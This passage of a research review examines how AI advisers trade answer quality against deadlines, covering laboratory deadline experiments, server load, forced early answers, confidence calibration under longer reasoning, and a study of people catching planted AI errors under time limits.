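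The deadline studies offered only "accept" and "reject", and defaulted to rejection if no answer arrived in time. Over 600 new decisions, thinking mode scored 0.005 points per decision more than fast mode with a 2.1-second deadline, 0.062 more with 4 seconds and 0.123 more with 60. At 2.1 seconds, 98.8% of fast answers arrived in time but only 54.5% of thinking answers did. In one case, a single reading made the sample 99.98% likely to be good. Fast mode rejected it after about a second and thinking mode accepted it after 3.7 seconds, so with the 2.1-second deadline the laboratory rejected a good sample either way.

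Thinking did not clearly help the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, even without a deadline. Its regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. A model whose quick answers are already good may gain little from more time.

Thinking mattered more when Haiku had to diagnose equipment faults from six yes-or-no sensor readings. The researchers chose 120 cases, mostly close calls, and scored the answers on a wider scale, on which the worst mistake lost 33 points. Haiku took an average of 21 seconds to answer with thinking and 1.1 seconds without it. With a 60-second deadline, thinking improved the score by 3.03 points per case. With a ten-second deadline, the difference was 0.30 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

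In another set of cases, only one in a hundred involved a fault. On these cases, a rule that calculated the probability of a fault and compared it with a threshold had a regret of 0.005, while Haiku's regret was 0.015 with thinking and 4.57 without. An organisation that can write down such a calculation can run it almost instantly and doesn't need to wait for a model.

### Late answers may be the most valuable

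An adviser's delivered value is the fraction of its answers that arrive in time, multiplied by the average gain of those answers over the fallback. Using the average gain of all answers instead gives the same result only if late and on-time answers are equally good on average. Suppose half the answers arrive in time, and on-time answers gain 0.05 while late ones gain 0.35. The average gain of all answers is 0.2, which would predict a delivered value of 0.1, but the actual value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction.

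To find the error in general, let *t* be the share of answers that arrive in time, and let *a* and *b* be the average gains of on-time and late answers. The average gain of all answers is *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*. The prediction multiplies this by *t*, while the delivered value is only *ta*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

error = *t*(1 − *t*)(*b* − *a*).

With the figures above, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.075, which is how far the predicted 0.1 exceeds the actual 0.025. Statisticians would call this error minus the covariance between an answer's value and its being on time, where covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The error is zero if all answers are on time or all are late, and for a given difference in value it is largest when half are late. If some answers are unusable, *t*, *a* and *b* describe only the usable ones, and the error is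 multiplied by the share of answers that are usable.

To measure the error in practice, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one fast and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new decisions, under a prompt that allowed 60 seconds. They recorded when each answer arrived and calculated the effect of shorter deadlines. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking answers would have been on time. These gained 0.05 points on average, while the late ones would have gained 0.25 if they had counted. Multiplying the average gain of all thinking answers by the share on time predicts 0.073 points per decision, against 0.048 for fast mode. Counting only the answers that were on time, thinking gained 0.023 points per decision, less than half as much as fast mode.

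Some of this error came from mixing different kinds of decision. When the researchers compared only decisions with the same task, number of measurements and collection batch, the prediction for thinking fell to 0.047, still twice the actual result.

Haiku varies how much it thinks from case to case, which helps to explain the pattern. With thinking enabled, 96% of the answers that arrived within 2.1 seconds involved no thinking. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, but none arrived in time. The hardest cases may both take longer and leave more room for improvement, so these figures do not prove that thinking made the answers better.

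The researchers repeated the exercise on 300 new decisions. Multiplying the averages again overstated thinking's advantage over fast mode, by 0.019 points compared with 0.024 the first time. But fast mode, which had delivered 0.025 more than thinking in the first run, delivered 0.025 less in the repeat, with a margin of error that included zero. The evidence that separate averages can mislead is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which mode to use when only two seconds are available.

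### The best model depends on the deadline

Another study compared six settings of four Claude models on 480 decisions, divided equally among easy, conflicting and hard ones. The table gives the points each setting delivered per decision. The exact calculation would have delivered 0.476. "Accelerated" is Anthropic's paid option for faster output.

| Setting | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
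| Haiku 5.5, fast | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, fast | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, thinking, accelerated | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |

Sonnet's fast mode performed better in 2.1 seconds than Haiku did with a minute to think. A buyer with a short deadline might therefore do better with a stronger model that barely reasons than with a weaker one that reasons at length. With four seconds or more, accelerated Opus performed best.

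The stronger models also slowed down most on hard decisions, where they were most needed. Opus made the best choice on 88% of hard decisions, but its median time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy ones to 7.8 on hard ones. No setting delivered more than 0.044 of a possible 0.422 points on hard decisions within 2.1 seconds. Only 2.5% of ordinary cases in the simulated laboratory were hard decisions, so a test on ordinary cases could easily have missed this. All four models come from one company, and the data come from a single hour.

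### What an unsafe fallback changes

This laboratory rejects the sample if the answer is late, so an answer adds value only if it leads the laboratory to accept a good one. Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers as if the laboratory accepted the sample, good or bad, when the answer was late. With this scoring, multiplying the averages understated the advantage of thinking at 4 and 6 seconds in both the original and repeat runs. At 2.1 seconds, the two runs gave conflicting results.

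This is probably because Haiku took longer to accept than to reject. With thinking on, its median time was 4.6 seconds for acceptances and 2.0 seconds for rejections. The valuable answers are those that differ from the fallback, so they usually come later when the fallback is to reject than when it is to accept.

The unsafe fallback also greatly increased the penalty for lateness. At 2.1 seconds, thinking went from 0.025 points behind fast mode to 0.222 behind in the original run, and from 0.025 ahead to 0.265 behind in the repeat.

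If an AI adviser on a computer network misses its deadline, the default may be that nobody blocks the intruder. In that case, the adviser adds value only when it recommends blocking. If it takes longer to recommend blocking than to dismiss false alarms, a deadline will cut off its most valuable answers, and the organisation won't be able to detect this from the adviser's accuracy or on-time rate. The organisation would have to record each recommendation together with its value and arrival time.

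### When everyone asks at once

Response times measured under light load may not hold in an emergency. The test that slowed Qwen3-8B by raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56 used the same laboratory decisions, with a 45-second deadline. Thinking mode gave a usable answer in time for 57 of the 72 scored decisions (79.2%) with 8 requests, but for only 1 (1.4%) with 56. The value it delivered fell from 0.194 points per decision to about zero. Fast mode always answered in time and delivered 0.281 points per decision at both loads.

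A hospital that lets its adviser think for as long as a quiet server allows could therefore get almost no answers during a mass-casualty incident. It could reserve computing capacity for such events, or have the adviser switch to fast mode as the queue grows. Even in fast mode, the average wait rose from 2.6 seconds to 14.2, which would be too long for a ten-second window.

Fast answers can share a server with slow ones. In another test, the researchers kept the number of simultaneous requests at 56 but switched 42 of them from fast to thinking. The fast requests they were monitoring slowed by only 0.15 seconds on average. A control room could run its analysts' long investigations on the same machine that gives duty officers quick answers, provided the total number of requests stays within the machine's capacity.

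The same kind of processor kept up when up to 56 simulated laboratories sent fast-mode requests as their work required, instead of in a burst. On Anthropic's servers, Haiku's median delay did not rise when the researchers sent five requests a second instead of one every two seconds, although in one minute-long block a tenth of the fast answers took more than 4.6 seconds. Five requests a second is still a very small surge compared with thousands of hospitals and companies turning to the same provider at once.

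### Asking for a fast answer and a slow one

Software can also request the fast answer and the thinking answer at the same time. The rule that Barazandeh and colleagues tested uses the thinking answer if it arrives in time, the fast answer if only that one does, and the fallback if neither does. Because the rule doesn't compare the quality of the answers, it uses a thinking answer that arrives in time even when only the fast one is right.

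On recorded answers at the five deadlines, the rule scored an average of 0.0077 points per decision more than whichever single mode did better at each deadline (95% confidence interval 0.0013 to 0.0123). The gain came at short deadlines, where answers from the thinking mode often arrived late. At 2.1 seconds, the rule scored 0.052 points and the better single mode scored 0.035. There was no gain at 10 or 60 seconds. Sending both requests cost 1.78 times as much as sending only the thinking request.

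A live trial on 600 new decisions, with deadlines of 2.1 and 4 seconds, was inconclusive because the interval around the estimated gain of 0.0125 ran from just below zero to 0.023. Calculations from recorded answers can also overstate a pair's performance, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. In a test that paired fast Haiku with Opus, 23 of Haiku's 240 fast answers differed from its earlier ones, and the pair delivered 0.085 points at 2.1 seconds instead of the 0.141 calculated from recordings.

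The live software held the fast answer until the deadline because it could act only once. An adviser could show the fast answer immediately as a draft. But sending both a fast and a slow request for every case would make a surge worse, so the adviser would need to drop the slow request when the server is busy.

### Tests in which the world keeps moving

Laboratory tests keep the evidence fixed while the model thinks, but in many emergencies the situation changes during that time, so an answer that suited the original evidence may no longer be right.

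*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests models on errands on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while they generate text. In one time-sensitive errand, the model must message colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program compares each change the model makes, and its timing, with a reference solution. The table shows GPT-5's results on time-sensitive errands and on errands that mainly required a long series of actions.

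| GPT-5 reasoning level | Long series of actions | Time-sensitive errands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

To separate the effect of delay from the models' ability, Froger and colleagues reran the time-sensitive errands with the clock stopped while the model generated text. GPT-5 at high reasoning then completed 34.4% of them, up from none when its delay counted. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

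Some failures were caused by the software that connected the models to the phone, which allowed only one action at a time even though some errands required several within a narrow window. The scores are also out of date, because the models are from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. A current model would still face the same conflict whenever its reasoning takes longer than the errand allows.

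*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of playing games that continue while the model thinks. The three games involved crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances after the model has generated a fixed number of tokens. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction. A "reactive" player used DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length, to choose a move at every step. A "planning" player let the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 think across several steps and then carried out its plan.

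On a scale where 1 is the best result observed, the planner's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when its allowance shrank from 32,000 tokens a step to 4,000. The reactive player kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. In one snake game, the reactive player went for the nearest food and trapped itself. The planner identified the trap but was still thinking about a position the snake had already left.

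Wen and colleagues then ran both models at once, in a system called AgileThinker. Before each move, the fast model reads the latest state of the game and whatever the slow model has written so far. This system still scored 0.58 with the smallest allowance and 0.50 in the hardest games. The paired requests in the laboratory were independent of each other, and the software picked one. Using the slow model's unfinished work in the fast answer seems closer to what an adviser would need when the situation changes every few seconds.

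The games ran very slowly. At the speed of DeepSeek's own service, an allowance of 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. AgileThinker again did best in a trial timed by the clock, with six-minute steps. It scored between 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, compared with 0.24 to 0.57 for the reactive player. This supports using tokens as a stand-in for time, but does not show whether the method would work with ten-second steps. Running two models also uses more computing than running one, and the fast model needs access to the slow one's reasoning. Wen and colleagues say OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not make their models' reasoning available.

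*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies much faster decisions. The models did no extended reasoning, and the researchers varied their speed by changing the models' size and the numerical precision of their calculations. Models from the Qwen2.5 family traded shares in a simulation based on one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon, in which faster traders got better prices. They also played the fighting game *Street Fighter* against each other.

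In trading, a model with 14 billion parameters earned 23.1% with a response time of 0.80 seconds. Lowering the precision of a fifth of its layers cut the response time to 0.71 seconds and raised the return to 26.5%. Lowering the precision of two-fifths cut the response time to 0.62 seconds, but the return fell to 12.9% because the decisions got worse. A model half the size responded in about 0.39 seconds and lost money. In *Street Fighter*, the best model had only 3 billion parameters and responded in about 0.2 seconds. A smaller, faster model did worse. The game accepts only about five moves a second, so responding in less than 0.2 seconds doesn't help. Similarly, an adviser gains nothing by answering before the person has finished reading the alert.

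The trading returns come from two shares on a single day, so they are weak evidence about how to trade. They do show a different kind of time pressure from the laboratory's fixed deadline, because the price in Kang and colleagues' market gets a little worse with each fraction of a second. A small gain in speed always helps when delay does gradual harm, as it might with a slowly worsening patient, but under a fixed deadline it helps only if it gets an answer in on time.

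### Getting a better answer in the same time

A language model can make several attempts at a question in parallel in little more time than it takes to make one. To produce each token, the processor has to load the model's parameters from memory, and with few requests this takes longer than the arithmetic. Parallel attempts can share each load. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested this approach on competition mathematics problems, taking the most common answer from the parallel attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from one to 16 improved the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters by nearly 10%, with almost no extra delay. Increasing it to 64 improved accuracy little further.

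One long chain of reasoning could match the accuracy of the parallel answers with about a ninth of the tokens, but it took 1.6 times as long. A person with thirty seconds would therefore choose the parallel answers, though a company that pays by the token would choose the long chain. Wang and colleagues also used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. This made one model up to 1.64 times as fast without changing the quality of its answers. With both methods, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 82.3% of the problems within a minute.

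Both methods rely on spare processing capacity, which a surge of requests would use up. Taking the most common answer also requires answers that software can compare, such as a triage level or a choice between "accept" and "reject". Sixteen written accounts of how an intruder entered a network would be harder to compare.

If software could predict that an answer would be late, it could change its approach before wasting the time. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2026) uses a small language model, trained on the lengths of the main model's past answers, to predict how many tokens the next answer will contain. A formula fitted to the particular machine then estimates the total time by adding the time to read the prompt to the time to generate those tokens. Suppose the machine reads a prompt in 2 seconds and generates 30 tokens a second. A 400-token answer would take about 15 seconds and fit a 20-second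 budget. With a safety margin that allows for an answer 50% longer, the estimate rises to 22 seconds, which is over the budget.

When the estimated time exceeds the budget, Fan and colleagues' system speeds up the main model by discarding part of the information it has stored about the prompt. They report that more answers finish in time while quality is maintained. Discarding part of a patient's record to save time seems risky, but an adviser could use the same estimate to decide when to switch to fast mode. The formula would need to account for current load, since one fitted on a lightly loaded machine would underestimate the time needed during a surge.

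A model can also do some of its reasoning before the question arrives. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2025) gave models the background to a mathematics problem without the question and let them work out what might be useful. Once the question came, the models needed about a fifth of the usual computation to reach the same accuracy. When several questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5.

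The benefit was greater when the question was easier to predict from the background. The method applies Horvitz's idea of using idle time to prepare for likely problems, and it works only if the background is available well before the question. A missile warning centre, for example, cannot analyse the radar track of a launch that has not yet happened.

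## Whether a model's unfinished answer and its confidence can be trusted

If an adviser is still reasoning at the deadline, software can either discard its work and use the fallback, or stop the reasoning and force an answer. A forced answer may be better than none, but the person who receives it needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

### Forcing an early answer

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how good such answers are. They used multiple-choice questions: 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and has ten options per question. The method works as follows:

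1. Let the model reason about a question without telling it when it will have to stop.
2. Cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and insert text that closes it. If the model has already finished, keep its own answer.
3. Read the probability the model gives to each answer letter as the next token, and take the most probable letter as its answer.
4. Record whether that answer is right and how much probability the correct option received.

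Qwen3-14B, an open model, got 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions right with no reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. When allowed to finish, it got 76.8%. At 50 tokens per second, the three limits would take about 10, 41 and 164 seconds, so raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens would add 5.8 percentage points and about two minutes. The calculations in decision theory require this kind of performance profile.

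The unfinished reasoning contained information about the question. When Carlon and colleagues replaced it with equally long reasoning about a different question, Qwen's accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points.

However, the averages combine finished and unfinished answers. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen had finished 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions, and the remaining questions were not a typical sample. Overall accuracy rose with the token limit, but accuracy on the questions still unfinished did not rise steadily. An adviser that is still reasoning when time runs out is probably working on a hard case, so the person should trust its answer less than the average accuracy would justify.

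A forced answer may also be slow to arrive. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped open models between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy was mostly higher after later stops, but models stopped early often kept reasoning inside the answer. After a stop at 30%, some answers were up to ten times as long as usual. An organisation that interrupts a model to save time should therefore also limit the answer's length or require a fixed format, such as a triage level only.

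Wu and colleagues could not run this test on closed models, because the companies' interfaces do not let users interrupt the reasoning and demand an answer. A hospital that buys such a model can choose a lower effort level or ask for a provisional answer at the start, but it likewise cannot force an answer after forty seconds.

### Lower effort or an interruption

Suppose an AI adviser has time for about 500 tokens. The organisation could run it at high effort and interrupt it, or at low effort, where it would probably finish. Carlon and colleagues compared these options on two of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let each model finish at low or medium effort, then forced an answer from the same model at high effort after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate.

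With a limit of 512 tokens for every setting, lower effort was ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points, and most of that lead came from questions that only lower effort had finished. On questions that neither had finished, the researchers found no clear difference, so the lead does not mean that each token of low-effort reasoning is worth more. High effort could also be more accurate if it had time to finish. The better setting therefore depends on whether high effort usually finishes before the deadline, which an organisation can measure on its own cases.

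### Telling the model about the deadline

Telling a model how long it has may not help it plan its reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen a token limit and asked it to be concise, its reasoning became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. The median length on MMLU-Pro stayed between 881 and 929 tokens whether the stated limit was 512 or 16,384. On GPQA Diamond, only 1.9% of responses kept to the tightest limit. Accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower when the stated limit matched the one enforced than when it didn't, with a margin of error that included zero.

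The researchers could identify the stated limit with over 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason. Once the reasoning began, they mostly could not. The model had taken in the number but apparently did not use it to track the remaining time.

Carlon and colleagues got better results with a plainer instruction, which asked Qwen to reason concisely and give priority to an early usable answer. Accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, as the median length fell from 1,083 tokens to 679. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in cases Qwen left unfinished both with and without the instruction, so the unfinished reasoning had improved too. At 2,048 tokens the gain was only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

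Using a deadline can require reasoning. In Barazandeh and colleagues' simulated laboratory, the model had to infer from a timetable that no time remained for more work. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases when it thought first, but in only 74 in fast mode. A fast adviser may need an explicit "decide now" instruction from software, because it may not infer from a timetable that it must decide.

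Asking a model to hurry after it has started reasoning is riskier. Wu and colleagues inserted requests such as "Please answer faster" partway through the reasoning. The models generally wrote less afterwards, but on hard mathematics and programming problems some of them abandoned their reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this "panic", and it accounted for over 90% of the errors the requests caused.

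These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Carlon and colleagues cut off both kinds of reasoning at the same point, while Wu and colleagues compared a hurried answer with the one the model would have given without being hurried. Asking a model to hurry may still be worthwhile if it would otherwise be cut off.

New evidence, such as a patient's blood result, can also arrive while the adviser is reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by changing a number in a mathematics problem, or a requirement in a programming task, after the model had begun. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. About 80% of the errors occurred because the model doubted the new information or failed to work it into its answer. Adding a short instruction solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder tasks.

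### When more reasoning changes the answer

Models often keep generating text after they have reached the right answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) gives an example in which a model found the answer within 500 tokens and then generated 452 more. Software that recognised this point could have given the person the answer in about half the time.

*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes software that checks a model's intermediate answers and cancels the rest of the reasoning once it accepts one. On 768 questions, this cut the average time from 7.5 seconds to 5.0 and reduced the number of correct answers only from 654 to 652. The software stopped on a wrong answer 25 times, but in 23 of those cases the model would also have been wrong with full reasoning.

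A simpler rule, accepting the first answer that a model repeats in consecutive trials, did much worse on harder problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, repeatedly asked a model with 7 billion parameters for a trial answer as it worked on olympiad questions. Answers accepted under this rule were correct 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% when the model finished its reasoning. On a problem with many steps, a model can repeat a wrong answer several times before it finds the mistake, so an adviser whose draft has stayed the same for ten seconds may still change its answer.

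Even so, more thinking time corrects only a minority of wrong answers. Carlon and colleagues took reasoning from Qwen that had led to a wrong forced answer and tested whether the model would correct it. The model gave the correct answer in 20.0–30.1% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 26.5–38.2% after a long continuation. In 35.8–55.8% of the continuations, it ended with the same wrong answer.

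More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models sometimes discard correct answers given to them. This pattern may be partly because harder questions take longer and also produce more errors, so experiments that limit reasoning are better evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Ambiguity led the models to make harmful corrections to their own reasoning, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. A security analyst makes similar inferences when deciding whether an unusual login is an attack or an employee working late.

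### Questions the evidence cannot settle

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody can tell from the available information. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested seven models on 31 questions of this kind, mostly forecasts of events without precedent and questions about invented things. The options included "cannot be determined", and only that counted as correct. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions.

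| Instruction | Correct on questions with no determinate answer |
| --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no limit | 62.1% |

Reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points on 14 arithmetic and probability questions that did have an answer. On the other questions, most of the harm came from the first three steps of reasoning, which lowered accuracy by 10.6 points. Removing the limit on steps lowered it by another 4.4. Shortening an adviser's reasoning would therefore recover little of the loss unless the adviser stopped reasoning almost entirely.

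In a pilot test, when Mistral-7B answered directly, it responded in two of three attempts that a forecast about an international AI treaty could not be determined. With a few steps of reasoning it did so once, and with more it always gave a specific answer. But on a question about an invented field of study, it correctly responded that there was no answer only when it reasoned for longer.

The effect also varied between models in the main experiment. One model with 14 billion parameters lost nearly forty points, while the two weakest models lost nothing or improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the strongest of the seven, also seemed to lose points, but this result was less certain. The models were instructed to write out steps in their replies, so the experiment does not directly test the effort settings of current reasoning models.

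An ambiguous alarm resembles these questions in that more reasoning about the same evidence cannot settle it. A few radar returns may fit a missile, a satellite launch or a faulty sensor equally well. Further reasoning can produce a plausible story for one of them, which an officer might mistake for evidence. Unlike an invented field of study, though, an alarm has a true explanation, which later evidence may reveal. Bogdan deliberately excluded such cases and gives medical diagnosis from incomplete evidence as an example where reasoning often helps.

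The scoring also doesn't match what people need in an emergency. An officer or a nurse has to decide what to do, even if the decision is to wait, and "cannot be determined" is less useful to them than an estimate such as "about 30% likely to be an attack". Bogdan's experiment does not show whether reasoning would make such estimates less accurate.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models trained to reason tend to answer questions they should decline. It compared ordinary models with related reasoning models on factual questions. An ordinary model with 14 billion parameters declined to answer 1,136 times, while the two reasoning models of the same size declined 102 and 103 times. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 3% of the time, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by about 70 percentage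 points on average.

### Whether reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning improves calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The most favourable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with related non-reasoning models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

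Yoon and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at each tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they reasoned for longer, although their accuracy changed little. One model with 32 billion parameters got 69.7% of a set of general knowledge questions right with no reasoning and 72.7% with its full reasoning, while its calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.042. An interrupted adviser could therefore be almost as accurate as usual, but its confidence would be a much less reliable guide to which answers to check.

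The researchers had another model edit the reasoning to find out which part mattered. Removing the passages in which the model considered alternatives and went back over its work raised the calibration error from 0.042 to 0.161, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence raised the error only to 0.063. Forcing models to continue after they had finished, by adding the word "Wait", did not reliably help.

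Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that the effect of more reasoning effort on calibration depended on how much it improved accuracy. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which consists of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, high effort made it more confident in its wrong answers, which raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

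Zeng and colleagues let models choose how long to reason about science questions. Calibration showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning and became slightly worse beyond that in the smaller models. Because the models chose the lengths, the longest reasoning may have come mostly from the hardest questions.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions at four levels of reasoning. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage points with no reasoning and by 24.5 with the most. The researchers argue that reasoning can make a model overconfident because the model builds a case for its first guess, but their data do not show overconfidence rising with more reasoning.

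Hiremath and Hiremath base their claim partly on expected calibration error, which was highest with a little reasoning. This error can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, but with the most reasoning they report an error of 0.015 and a gap of 0.245. The two figures cannot both be right if they describe the same answers. In addition, only 42% of the replies in the study were usable. The study gives some evidence that a small model can remain badly overconfident at every length of reasoning, but little evidence that longer reasoning is the cause.

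The other studies are easier to reconcile because two of them tested both Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a related model trained to reason. Each cell of the table lists the ordinary model first.

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 | Zeng and colleagues |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | Yoon and colleagues |
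| General knowledge (NonambigQA) | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | Yoon and colleagues |
| Difficult facts that both models attempted | 17.4% → 17.5% | 0.591 → 0.640 | Zeng and colleagues |

The reasoning model was better calibrated where it found many more right answers than the other model, and where both already knew about half the answers or more. It was worse calibrated where both knew fewer than one in five. This may be because considering alternatives helps a model that knows the answer see that the others fit less well, while a model that doesn't know it may only collect arguments for a guess. Mei and colleagues found the same split between science questions and difficult facts when they varied effort within a single model.

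This would make an adviser's confidence least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where the person most needs it. When Mei and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model to find flaws in the reasoning before stating a confidence level, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 became better calibrated, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

The models in these calibration studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, which is some reason to expect improvement.

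### Quick answers that rule out the truth

The probabilities a model assigns internally can mislead, as its stated confidence can. Carlon and colleagues measured the probability that gpt-oss assigned to each option. When the model finished at low or medium effort, it gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 on 20.9–36.0% of questions. When they interrupted it at high effort after the same number of tokens, this happened on only 0.2–11.7%. The lower-effort answers were right more often, but when they were wrong, the model had often given the correct option almost no probability.

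Two proper scoring rules ranked the settings differently. Lower effort had the better Brier score in seven of eight comparisons, but the interrupted high-effort answers had the better log loss in all eight. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. Suppose one wrong answer gives the correct option a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.001%. The squared gap between that probability and 1 is 0.98 for the first answer and almost 1 for the second, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them, but their log losses are 4.6 and 11.5.

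Which score matters more depends on how the organisation uses the probabilities. If an officer only needs the most likely explanation, lower effort is better. If the adviser's probability feeds into a calculation in which a missed attack is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, the difference between 1% and 0.001% could change the decision.

### Answering only when confident

An adviser could also leave a case to the person unless its confidence is high enough. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested such a rule with different amounts of computation. More computation led to more correct answers and raised the models' confidence in those answers, so more of them could pass a threshold. The researchers also proposed scoring models with a penalty for wrong answers, since most tests treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer.

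Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining to answer scores zero. The adviser should then answer only when it is at least 90% confident, the same threshold as for the irreversible actions in the earlier worked example. After 10 seconds, a hypothetical adviser reaches this threshold on 40 of 100 cases and is right on 37 of them, which gives 37 − 9 × 3 = 10 points. After 30 seconds, it reaches the threshold on 60 cases and is right on 56, which gives 56 − 9 × 4 = 20 points. The extra time is worthwhile if the delay does no harm.

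But suppose the longer reasoning also makes the adviser overconfident on ten unclear cases, and it gets five of them wrong. It now answers 70 cases and gets 61 right, so it scores 61 − 9 × 9 = −20. It gives many more right answers than it did after 10 seconds, but the organisation would do better if it never answered. Raising the threshold would help only if the adviser were less confident in those ten cases than in the others.

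The timing of a refusal also matters. If a triage adviser reports after ten seconds that it is unsure, the nurse can use the remaining time to examine the patient. If it keeps reasoning to try to reach the confidence threshold, then declines to answer just before the deadline, the nurse has lost that time and has no answer, unless the adviser showed its uncertainty from the start.

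## Experiments on people who receive AI advice under time pressure

The argument for answering early depends on people using the spare seconds to find the adviser's mistakes. In the worked example on decision theory, a hypothetical person with a full minute catches half of them. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them a time limit, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

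### Whether extra seconds help people catch errors

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 paid online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The participants saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more. For each of these 36, they saw a program's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

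Participants rejected these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In a linear fit, the rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per additional second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

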